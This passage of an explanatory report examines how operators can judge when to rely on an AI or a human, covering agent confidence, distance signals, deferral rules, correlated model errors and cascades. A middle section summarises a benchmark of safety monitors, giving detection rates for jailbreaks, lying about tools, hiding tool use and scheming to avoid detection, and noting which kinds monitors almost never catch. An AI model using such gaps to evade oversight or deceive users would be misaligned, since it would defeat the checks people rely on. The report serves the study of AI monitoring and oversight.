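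Halfway through the task, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their early confidence was about a path they didn't finish. On one benchmark, 87% of the runs contained at least one such switch. Confidence was also far too high, averaging 77% at the halfway point, while only 31% of the runs succeeded.

For web research, Li, Yu and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. They treated confidence below 80% as a warning of failure. At the end of a task, 95% of these warnings were correct, but they caught only 46% of the failures. Halfway through, 68% were correct, hardly better than warning on every run, since 62% of runs failed. Restarting also gave more right answers for the same number of steps than interrupting the agent to make it reconsider.

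Early confidence was more informative for command-line tasks, where an agent can't easily undo its actions. The AUROC of the agents' confidence was 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end, well above the figures from Kaddour and colleagues for finished code. This may be because the command-line agents had seen the output of their own commands, whereas the reviewers in the other study could only read the code. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) also found that tools for gathering evidence made agents severely overconfident, while tools for checking results kept their confidence closer to their accuracy.

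Developers may be able to improve the early signal. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents to match their confidence at each step to the eventual outcome, which made early confidence more reliable. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate model on features of complete runs, such as how uncertain the agent was in the early steps.

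### What can replace distance from the training data?

The hospital can compare a new X-ray with every image its fracture model learned from, but providers of commercial language models rarely disclose their training data. Even with access, the hospital would find something similar to almost any question in such a large collection.

Similarity would also miss some common mistakes. A question about an obscure person's birthday looks much like one about Einstein's, but the training data may give the first date once and the second thousands of times. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In their own test, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

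Engineers use several substitutes for distance from the training data. One is perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. It is e raised to the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of 0.1, it is 10. Operators who can't get these probabilities from the commercial model can calculate perplexity with an open-weight model, but the result then measures how unlikely the text is according to the open-weight model.

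Another option is to build a reference set, for example from past questions whose answers the hospital has checked. An open-weight model can turn each question into an embedding, and the hospital can use nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis distance as before. A large distance now means that the question is unlike those the hospital has checked, rather than unlike the training data, so the hospital has little evidence of the recommending model's accuracy on it. That is arguably a more useful warning, although the open-weight model's embeddings may miss differences that affect the recommending model's answers.

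### A benchmark for monitors

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava et al., 2026) tests whether such substitutes help detect kinds of unsafe behaviour that were absent from a monitor's training data. Many developers use a guard model, a classifier that estimates the chance that a conversation is unsafe. Existing guard models were trained on huge, varied safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. The researchers therefore trained their own on about 85,000 conversations, deliberately leaving out seven kinds of failure, and then tested them on those seven.

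They combined the guard model's score with perplexity, Mahalanobis distance in the guard model's activations, or both. Each monitor had a threshold that flagged 1% of safe, familiar conversations. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations that monitors built on a nine-billion-parameter model caught:

| Kind of failure | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance | With distance and perplexity |
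|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe replies | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming to avoid detection | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
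| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

The published averages, 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both signals, include the familiar failures. On the seven new kinds alone, they fall to 31.3% and 39.2%. The gain from using both signals varied by kind of failure, and every monitor missed nearly all the insecure code and most of the deception about tools. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a few odd tokens in a false report about a tool barely change it. An ensemble of five guard models did slightly worse than one because their scores were so similar.

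Adding the signals worked better than using a larger guard model. In another family of models, the best combination with 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat a guard model about 20 times larger.

Distance also caused false alarms. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none, but the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set cut this to 7.6% without reducing the average detection rate. An operator can therefore remove most of the false alarms from a new kind of input by checking a few harmless examples and adding them to the reference set.

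The benchmark tests for unsafe behaviour rather than wrong answers, so it doesn't show how well distance would detect mistakes in a medical reply. But these monitors need only the text of a conversation, so an operator could run one beside a commercial model without access to that model's activations.

### What can an operator of a commercial model use today?

| Signal | What the operator needs | Available for a closed commercial model? |
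|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probabilities from the provider | Sometimes |
| Stated confidence | Text replies | Yes |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Several text replies per question | Yes, at several times the cost |
| Activation probe | The model's weights | No, unless the provider builds it |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities from any model | Yes, with a separate open-weight model |
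| Distance from a reference set | Checked past cases and an embedding model | Yes |

Stated confidence is the best signal to start with, because it takes little computation and did well on finished research tasks. But its quality varies so much between models that the operator has to test it on the specific model and task. Repeated sampling is worth the extra computation for short factual answers that the model may be making up, though it can't catch a mistake the model repeats every time. Distance from a reference set adds a warning when a question is unlike any the operator has checked.

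All of these require someone to establish which past answers were right. In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that calibration and similar measures help least when a model produces plans or predicts an enemy's intentions. Staff can check whether a model identified a vehicle correctly, but not whether a forecast is right before they act on it. Even afterwards, a plan that failed may have been the best one available.

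## When is the human more likely to be right than the AI?

Confidence and distance may help an operator judge how often the AI is right on similar cases, but the operator also needs to know how often the person taking over is right on them.

Let *a* and *h* be the local accuracies of the AI and the doctor, meaning the share of cases like this one that each gets right. Accepting the AI's recommendation leads to a mistake with probability 1 − *a*, and handing the case to the doctor does so with probability 1 − *h*. If all mistakes are equally serious, the doctor should decide when *h* > *a*, and otherwise the AI's answer should stand. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) use the same rule in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* as the standard for software that chooses between a model and a person.

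Suppose an AI recommends "fracture" with 62% confidence and is right on 62% of similar images, while the clinicians on duty are right on only 55%. Overriding the AI on 100 such images would add seven mistakes. Its answer should therefore stand unless someone can get a better image, even though its low confidence might seem to call for an override.

In the second case, the AI reports 90% confidence in its reading of an image from the new machine. When the hospital checked similar images, the AI was right on 70% of them and the hospital's clinicians were right on 80%. Overriding the AI on such images would therefore mean ten fewer mistakes per 100. A clinician who compared their 80% accuracy with the AI's 90% confidence would wrongly accept the recommendation.

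The comparison can also depend on what the AI recommended. In the test of three tools on children's X-rays, *Multivendor comparison study of artificial intelligence software for automated fracture detection* found that when a tool reported no injury, it was right at least 91.6% of the time for forearms and lower legs, and at least 79.5% of the time for elbows. To justify overriding a no-injury result, a doctor would have to be right on more than nine in ten of those forearms, but only about eight in ten of those elbows.

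### How much is there to gain?

Choosing between the AI and the human matters only when one of them is right and the other wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, counted such cases among 3,957 questions, many of which involved checking AI systems for lies or unsafe plans. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, and groups of three people recruited online were right on 62.5%. The groups were right and the model wrong on 12.7%, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%.

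Shi and colleagues found that confidence was not a reliable way to choose between the human's answer and the AI's. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the policy that did best on the test data for each combination, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below that of relying on the human alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

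A human isn't necessarily more likely to be right when the AI has low confidence, because questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked at the questions on which their AI had low confidence. The AI was right on 37.7% of them, while people working alone were right on 28.4%. Giving all of these questions to people would have made the results worse.

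### Adding the costs of review and of different mistakes

The decision also depends on the cost of a doctor's time. If a review costs a share *c* of what a mistake costs, handing over the case is worthwhile only if *h* − *a* > *c*. In the earlier example, a wrong reading cost 20 times as much as a radiologist's time, so *c* is 0.05. At that value, handing over is worthwhile in the second invented case, where the clinicians are right 80% of the time and the AI 70%, but it would not be if the clinicians were right only 74% of the time.

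Mistakes can also differ in cost. Suppose a missed fracture is five times as bad as a false alarm, and 30 of 100 similar X-rays show a fracture:

| Who decides | Missed fractures | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6 | 6 | 88% | 6 × 5 + 6 = 36 |
| Doctor | 2 | 14 | 84% | 2 × 5 + 14 = 24 |

The doctor is less accurate than the AI but makes less harmful mistakes. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, letting the doctor decide prevents 12 units of harm per 100 images, or 0.12 per image. The hospital should therefore let the doctor decide as long as the burden of reviewing an image is less than 0.12 units.

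The relative harm of the two errors also determines whether a second reading is worth having. If missing a fracture is five times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should treat the patient whenever the chance of a fracture exceeds 1/6, because at 1/6 the expected harm of not treating (5 × 1/6) equals the expected harm of treating (1 × 5/6). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, and if a false alarm is five times as bad, it is 5/6.

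Suppose the AI puts the chance of a fracture at 40%, and a radiologist's reading would either raise it to 60% or lower it to 20%, with equal probability. If the hospital treats patients when the chance of a fracture is above 1/2, the reading is useful, because a rise to 60% changes the decision from no treatment to treatment. The same reading would make no difference at a threshold of 1/6, where the hospital treats the patient whatever the radiologist finds, or at 5/6, where it never does.

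Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that the value of asking a person equals the average loss from sticking with the model's decision after hearing the person's answer. If no possible answer would change the decision, asking has no value, however much the answer improves the predicted probabilities.

One test used 500 chest X-rays, five radiologists and five conditions, giving 25 combinations of reader and condition. At a threshold of 1/2, the more a radiologist's reading improved the model's probabilities for an image, the more valuable the reading tended to be for the decision (an average correlation of 0.48). At a threshold of 1/6, the correlation disappeared. At 5/6, the readings had any estimated value in only 7 of the 25 combinations. Even among the 10% of images on which model and radiologist disagreed most, an average of 97.4% of readings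 had no estimated value. A hospital that sends radiologists the images with the strongest disagreement could therefore waste much of their time.

### How can a doctor beat a well-calibrated model?

A model can be calibrated and still lack information that would settle the case. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 100 wrist X-rays, and 60 of the wrists are broken. It recommends "fracture" for all of them with 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, because 60 of the 100 recommendations are right.

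The doctor can also press on the bone. It is tender in 54 of the 60 broken wrists and in 8 of the 40 unbroken ones. A doctor who diagnoses a fracture whenever the bone is tender is right about 54 broken wrists and 32 unbroken ones, or 86 of the 100. The advantage comes entirely from the examination, so the doctor need not be better than the model at reading X-rays.

Nalisnick and colleagues describe an ideal model that uses all the diagnostic information in the image. To beat this model on average, a person needs information from outside the image, such as the patient's history or an account of the fall.

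Real models fall short of this ideal, so a doctor can sometimes do better with the same image. For example, the model that was well calibrated at 80% across wrists and elbows was right on only 65% of the elbows. A doctor who is right on 75% of elbows should decide those cases, even though 75% is below the model's 80% confidence.

### Why does software struggle to know when to defer to the doctor?

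Engineers automate the choice with a component, often called a rejector, that assigns each case to the model or the doctor. It estimates the doctor's chance of being right on that case and compares that estimate with the model's confidence.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that if this component sorts cases into groups and correctly estimates the doctor's average accuracy in each, it makes the best possible choices only when no group mixes cases where the doctor is better with cases where the model is better. For example, if it groups children's wrists and elbows together, and the doctor is better only on elbows, it will send either the wrists or the elbows to the wrong decision-maker.

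This requirement gets harder to meet as the doctor's expertise becomes more specific. A specialist who beats the model only on certain elbow fractures at certain ages is useful only if the rejector can identify those cases. In the extreme, the rejector would have to capture so much of the specialist's knowledge that the hospital might no longer need the specialist.

Better training can't make up for information that only the doctor has. Suppose the model is right on 80% of a group of similar images, whether or not the patient can say where it hurts. The doctor is right on 95% when the patient can and 55% when the patient can't, and each happens half the time. The rejector, which chooses between the model and the doctor, sees only the image, so it compares the model's 80% with the doctor's average of 75%. It therefore keeps the model's answer for every image in the group, and the hospital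 gets 80% right. Handing over only the patients who can describe their pain would give 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%.

The doctor in this example knows whether the patient can speak, so the doctor is better placed than the software to make the choice. Experiments on people's use of AI advice address whether doctors make that choice well. Engineers could also record what the doctor knows and give it to the rejector. For cases where the person has a lot of private information, Nalisnick and colleagues suggest collecting answers from both the person and the AI and combining them.

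### Why not follow whoever is more confident?

Even if the AI and the doctor are both well calibrated, following the more confident one, which seems the simplest way to combine their answers, can give worse results than either of them alone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*.

Their construction can be turned into an example with 24 X-rays. Each row of the table is a group for which the AI gives one probability of a fracture and the doctor another:

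| X-rays | Truth | AI's probability | Doctor's probability | More confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No fracture | 40% | 70% | Fracture (wrong) |
| 2 | Fracture | 40% | 100% | Fracture (right) |
| 7 | Fracture | 100% | 70% | Fracture (right) |
| 3 | No fracture | 70% | 40% | Fracture (wrong) |
| 2 | Fracture | 100% | 40% | Fracture (right) |
| 7 | Fracture | 70% | 100% | Fracture (right) |

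The human and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. For example, the AI gives ten X-rays a 70% probability of showing a fracture, and seven of them do. Each decision-maker is right on 19 of the 24 X-rays when working alone, but following the more confident one gives only 18 right answers. The rule fails because a probability of 70% is an average over ten X-rays, and none of the three that the other decision-maker rates at 40% shows a fracture.

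The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer, including averaging them or taking a majority vote. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same decision-maker, it will be less accurate than the worst decision-maker on some set of cases. Calibration doesn't rule this out, though the theorem doesn't show how often it happens in practice.

An exception arises when someone is calibrated and completely certain, because a calibrated person is never wrong when completely certain. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could therefore make all the decisions while the other corrects only obvious errors. A doctor who can see bone through the skin should override "no fracture" however confident the AI is. A doctor who is 95% sure has no such guarantee, because they may be right less than 95% of the time in cases where the AI disagrees.

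The other solution is to collect data on both decision-makers together. In the example, a hospital that had recorded both probabilities alongside the true diagnosis would know that 40% from one and 70% from the other always meant no fracture, and could then get all 24 right.

### Do unfamiliar cases belong to people?

Many designers assume that people adapt to new situations better than models do. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024), a thesis on fraud detection, applies this assumption in a system that sends cases unlike the training data straight to human experts. The system did better than existing methods, especially when the data changed, but the experts were simulated, so the result doesn't show that real experts cope well with unfamiliar cases.

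In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, management professor Michael Santoro challenges the assumption that humans judge better than AI when context matters or a situation is new. He imagines soldiers who have been warned of a threat involving a white van and must judge each white van by its movements and surroundings. He argues that engineers can in principle build such cues into a model if they are systematic enough to guide a soldier. When the situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, he sees no reason to expect a single operator under extreme time pressure to do better.

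He would have commanders decide in advance how to balance missed threats against civilian harm. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, rather than overrule individual decisions under pressure.

Santoro is right that novelty alone doesn't justify an override, but his conclusion depends on his stated conditions of extreme time pressure and an operator with no more information than the system. The model in use may lack a cue that engineers could build into it. A soldier at a checkpoint may be able to question the driver, and an operator with a few minutes to spare can send a drone for a closer look.

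The operator may also be able to wait, which the simple comparison of *h* and *a* leaves out. Waiting makes most sense when *h* and *a* are both low and a delay does little harm. A doctor who can't tell whether a wrist is broken can splint it and repeat the X-ray a week or two later. A soldier facing a van that may carry explosives often can't wait, and Santoro's argument is strongest in such cases.

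Few studies measure how accurate people are on cases that are unfamiliar to the AI. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) did so with simple models and people recruited online, who worked without AI help. The unfamiliar cases were defendants younger than any in the training data, or biographies shorter than any in it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

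| Task | Familiar: people | Familiar: AI | Unfamiliar: people | Unfamiliar: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant break the terms of pretrial release? | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Will a defendant reoffend within two years? | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| What is this person's profession? | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

The AI lost most or all of its lead on the unfamiliar cases, but people didn't clearly overtake it on any task. Their 0.9-point lead on the first task wasn't statistically significant. People also did worse on young defendants than on older ones, so these cases were harder for everyone. Experienced judges might have done better than the participants.

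*The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier* (2022) also supports the idea that people cope better with poor images. It compared a classifier with six general physicians. The classifier's first diagnosis was right 43.2% of the time on photographs of adequate quality, but only 32.9% of the time on poor ones. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed with image quality and averaged 36.8% overall, which suggests that the classifier was more accurate on the good photographs and the physicians were more accurate on the poor ones.

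These results may not hold from one kind of unfamiliar case to another. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) fitted rules for combining human and AI predictions on some topics and tested them on others. Some rules worked just as well on a new topic, but others did worse, and it was hard to predict which.

A hospital has to check the accuracy of both the AI and its doctors, as X-rays of limbs in plaster casts show. According to *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection*, one tool correctly cleared 89.5% of children who had no fracture and no cast, but only 30.0% of children without a fracture who had a cast. That is a good reason to distrust the tool when it reports a fracture in a limb in plaster. But a cast also obscures the doctor's view, so the hospital still has to find out how often its doctors are right about such images.

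### Learning to defer

Engineers can train a model to judge whether it or a human expert is more likely to be right, a method called learning to defer. In a common version, the model has one output for each possible answer and an extra output for "defer to the expert". Each training example consists of an image, the correct answer and the expert's answer. Training raises the score of the correct answer and, whenever the expert was right, the score for deferring. On a new image, the model defers if that score is the highest. It therefore tends to defer on the kinds of image where the expert is usually right and the model has trouble.

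The system can't learn this without the expert's answers. The hospital in the example would need radiologists to read a large set of images on their own, including easy ones that it would normally leave to the AI. Pearson notes that many methods need every expert's answer on every training case, which is often too expensive. Many also don't account for the number of cases experts have time to review, and treat all mistakes as equally serious.

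Learning to defer doesn't remove the problem of unfamiliar cases either. A system trained only on adults has no data on how accurately the model or the radiologists read children's X-rays. It has to extrapolate from the adult cases, and Pearson warns that such systems perform poorly when the data change.

### When the expert's accuracy changes

Standard learning to defer assumes that an expert is equally reliable all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of the women without cancer early in the morning but only 71.7% by late morning. If the clinicians in the second invented case had the same 11-point drop, their accuracy would fall from 80% to 69%. The AI is right on 70% of those images, so overriding it would make sense early in the morning but not by late morning.

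Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and defers less often when the expert seems to be getting worse. It did better than standard learning-to-defer methods on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were simulated, although for the photographs their accuracy rose and fell as real people's did. Once deployed, the system can learn only from the cases it defers to the expert, and only after someone has checked the expert's answers.

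The choice of cases to hand over can itself make people less accurate. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When set to hand over about 10% of all images, the methods passed on 38% to 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. This is expected, because models are often least sure about rare conditions, but it means the radiologist sees a very different mix of patients from the hospital's.

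Pesenti and colleagues tested whether a skewed mix affects people by asking 226 participants to each sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "not smooth". Those who received mostly one type were less accurate on that type than those who received an even mix, probably because people expect a mixture and begin to doubt correct answers when the same one keeps coming up. The participants weren't specialists, and radiologists may be less affected. Still, a hospital that measures its radiologists' accuracy on an ordinary day's images may overestimate how well they will do on the ones the system sends them.

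### When the reference answer is wrong

The hospital needs the right answers to measure a person's or an AI's accuracy, and in medicine these often come from other people. Pervez, Hasan and Norrish (2026), in *Convolutional neural networks in paediatric fracture detection*, pooled studies of AI on children's X-rays that used human readers as the reference standard. In such a study, a fracture that the AI finds but the readers missed counts as a false alarm.

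Errors in the reference labels can reverse a comparison between the AI and a doctor. Suppose the readers who labeled the images are wrong on 6 of 100. Scored against their labels, an AI that is right on all 100 gets 94%, while a doctor who makes the same six mistakes as the readers gets 100%. A hospital relying on the published scores would let the doctor override the AI, even though the doctor is wrong on all six images where they disagree.

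Even leading experts make mistakes in reference answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions by the specialists who contributed them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong, but the specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected these, Astra was right on 49 of the 50. A physicist who had overridden Astra based on the original solutions would have replaced several right answers with wrong ones.

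In some published tests, most apparent AI failures come from errors in the test. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts. It attributed 86 apparent failures to faults in the questions or reference answers, 4 to the grading and 8 to the model.

The hospital can start by rechecking the images where the AI and the reference readers disagree. It should also recheck some where they agree, because both may have missed the same fracture. A later CT scan, or an X-ray that shows the bone healing, can settle the diagnosis without relying on the first readers.

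## What does a second model's opinion add?

The hypothetical hospital could use a second fracture model in two ways. It could run both models on every X-ray and treat disagreement as a warning, much like low confidence. Or it could let the second model, instead of a doctor, decide the cases where the first seems unreliable. Both uses fail when the two models make the same mistakes, because they won't disagree, and the second will repeat the first's wrong answer.

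### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose each model is right on 80 of 100 X-rays, and the only possible answers are "fracture" and "no fracture". If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 20% of 20%, or 4 X-rays. If they tend to fail on the same images, both might be wrong on 12:

| Outcome per 100 X-rays | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only the first right | 16 | 8 |
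| Only the second right | 16 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Accuracy when they agree | 64/68 = 94% | 72/84 = 86% |

With independent errors, disagreement exposes 16 of the first model's 20 mistakes. With shared errors, it exposes only 8.

In both columns, each model is right on exactly half of the disputed X-rays. When the models disagree, the first model's chance of being right therefore drops from 80% to 50%, which is a good reason to doubt it but no reason to prefer the second. A doctor who is right on 65% of the disputed images should decide them, even though both models are more accurate than that on the full set. The hospital has to measure the doctor's accuracy on the disputed images, since these may be hard for people too.

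When two models disagree, the more accurate one is still more likely to be right. If their accuracies are 90% and 80% and their errors are independent, they disagree on 26 of every 100 X-rays, and the more accurate model is right on 18 of those 26, or 69%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that gives the rate at which both models are wrong from their error rates, e₁ and e₂, and the correlation between their errors, ρ:

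both wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂))

For two models that are each wrong 20% of the time, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The 12% in the table corresponds to a correlation of 0.5.

### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

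Two models can choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict because they favour certain option letters. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) accounts for this in a small test on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got 14 questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of those. Their letter preferences alone would have produced about five matches. Some of the questions may have had faulty answer keys, which would make right answers look like shared mistakes.

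For yes-or-no cases, the relevant measure is how often both models are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors across 15 models from nine providers. The correlation averaged 0.46 on a mix of fairly easy questions and 0.38 on a harder set. With a correlation of 0.46, the formula gives a both-wrong rate of 11.4% for two models with 80% accuracy, so the "shared errors" column is the more realistic one.

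Buying the second model from another company helps only a little. On the easier questions, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 across them. Gorbett and colleagues asked pairs of open-weight models to judge the same claims, and used probes to read each model's verdict from its activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The individual models' accuracy also mattered, and it varied a lot between pairs.

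There may be better ways to choose a second model than by which company made it. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to measure how much structure each pair of models' replies had in common. Pairs with less in common tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. When groups of five models chosen this way answered by majority vote, they gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The method doesn't require checking whether any answers are correct, but the association between shared structure and shared errors was modest.

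Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a way to find some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. The operator asks both models separately about two opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one mistake. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

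### Do more models help?

Adding models brings quickly diminishing returns when their errors are correlated. If the errors of N equally good estimates all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as precise as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models to estimate unfamiliar quantities, and found a correlation of 0.591 between answers from different models. Thirty such answers are worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.591), or about 1.65 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth less than 1.7.

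A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote provided no way to tell which one.

### Shared training data and unfamiliar cases

Two models trained on similar data are likely to have been trained without the same kinds of examples. If both of the hospital's fracture models were trained only on adults, both may mistake a child's growth plate for a fracture. The hospital may have found that when the models agree, they are right 94% of the time on adults, but it can infer little from that about their accuracy on children.

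This is partly an inference, because the studies of correlated errors don't isolate the effect of training data. Ding lists shared biases from pre-training, common misconceptions and flawed questions as possible causes. Still, models agree on wrong answers in specialised subjects. On the Colombian law questions, the models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no items about 300 writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them.

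For children's X-rays, the hospital would probably get more from a second model trained on children's X-rays than from a more accurate one trained on adults'. It can test this by running both candidates on a few hundred children's X-rays with confirmed answers and counting how many of the first model's mistakes each one repeats. Those answers shouldn't come from another model. Kim and colleagues found that when one language model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

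### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap model handles every case first and passes those with low confidence to a stronger, more expensive one. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) sets the confidence threshold in the same way as Chow's rule, here by subtracting the stronger model's error rate and relative running cost from 1. If the stronger model is wrong 8% of the time and running it costs 2% as much as a mistake, the threshold is 1 − (0.08 + 0.02), or 90%. But cases that are hard for the cheap model are often hard for the stronger one too. If the stronger model is wrong on 25% of those, the threshold for them should be 73%. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) addresses this by grouping cases by the cheap model's confidence and comparing both models' calibrated confidence in each group. The cascade can then use the stronger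 model where it has the largest advantage.

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested cascades at Khan Academy on 2,100 decisions about whether students had explained a mathematical idea correctly. Scores are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with human experts after correcting for chance. The best cascade scored 0.802, close to the 0.819 that its large model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored alone, and it cost 76% less. The small model in that pair, Claude Haiku 4.5, already scored 0.783 alone, so there was little accuracy to gain.

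The cascade depended on how well the small model's confidence separated right decisions from wrong ones. Claude Haiku's stated confidence did this with an AUROC of 0.857. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used only three different confidence values, nearly always close to 100%, and no threshold made its cascade perform as well as the large model.

A cascade also needs a second model that is better on the cases it receives. Ding simulated a cascade that passed science and mathematics questions to the next larger of three GPT-4.1 versions when a model's repeated answers disagreed. Its accuracy peaked at 36%, while the middle version alone scored 40% on all the questions. The largest version scored only 33%, so passing hard questions to it made the results worse. These models are now old, but any hospital could make the same error by assuming that a more expensive model is better.

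*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) shows that changes in the data can make a cascade fail in several ways. On clean photographs in a ten-class task, the cascade was right 92.2% of the time, nearly matching the large network's 94.1%. With mild noise, the large network was still right on 84% and the small one on 67%. But the small network's confidence no longer reliably indicated which images to pass to the large one, so the cascade lost about 19 percentage points of accuracy that it could have recovered. In a task with 100 classes, severe noise reduced both networks' accuracy to about 10% or less, so passing images on was useless.

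When the photographs deteriorated gradually, the small network handed over 34% to 39% of them, compared with 50.5% otherwise, even though its answers were getting worse. A hospital that tracked only the number of handovers might mistake this drop for an improvement.

### Choosing among several models and people

With more than two possible decision-makers, the hospital can extend the rule for handing a case to a doctor. For each kind of case, it adds every candidate's error rate to the cost of using that candidate, again as a share of the cost of a mistake, and picks the lowest total. In this invented example, the cases are elbow X-rays:

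| Who decides | Error rate | Cost of use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Second model | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Radiologist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The radiologist should decide these cases. If the radiologist's error rate were 0.09, the total would be 0.14, and the second model should decide.

No method of choosing among models can be right when all of them are wrong. Chen tested 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%). An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%, so a hospital that wants to know how often all its models will be wrong together has to count those cases directly.

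Even below the limit, predicting which model will be right is hard. The best of Chen's 15 models answered 92.3% of the easier questions correctly, and a perfect choice of model for each question would have raised that to 96.7%. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing. The most successful closed only 9% of that gap, which could have been chance. Another used a language model that read descriptions of every model's strengths, but it sent every question to the same model.

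Some systems use a person as the final step. In *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) tested a cascade in which a small model could pass questions to a larger one or a human expert. The system adjusted its thresholds whenever the expert supplied an answer. Counting mistakes, computation and handovers together, the cascade did better than either model with the same human backup on three of four question sets. The gain was unclear on the fourth, which used questions from American medical board exams, probably because the models' confidence was unreliable on those questions.

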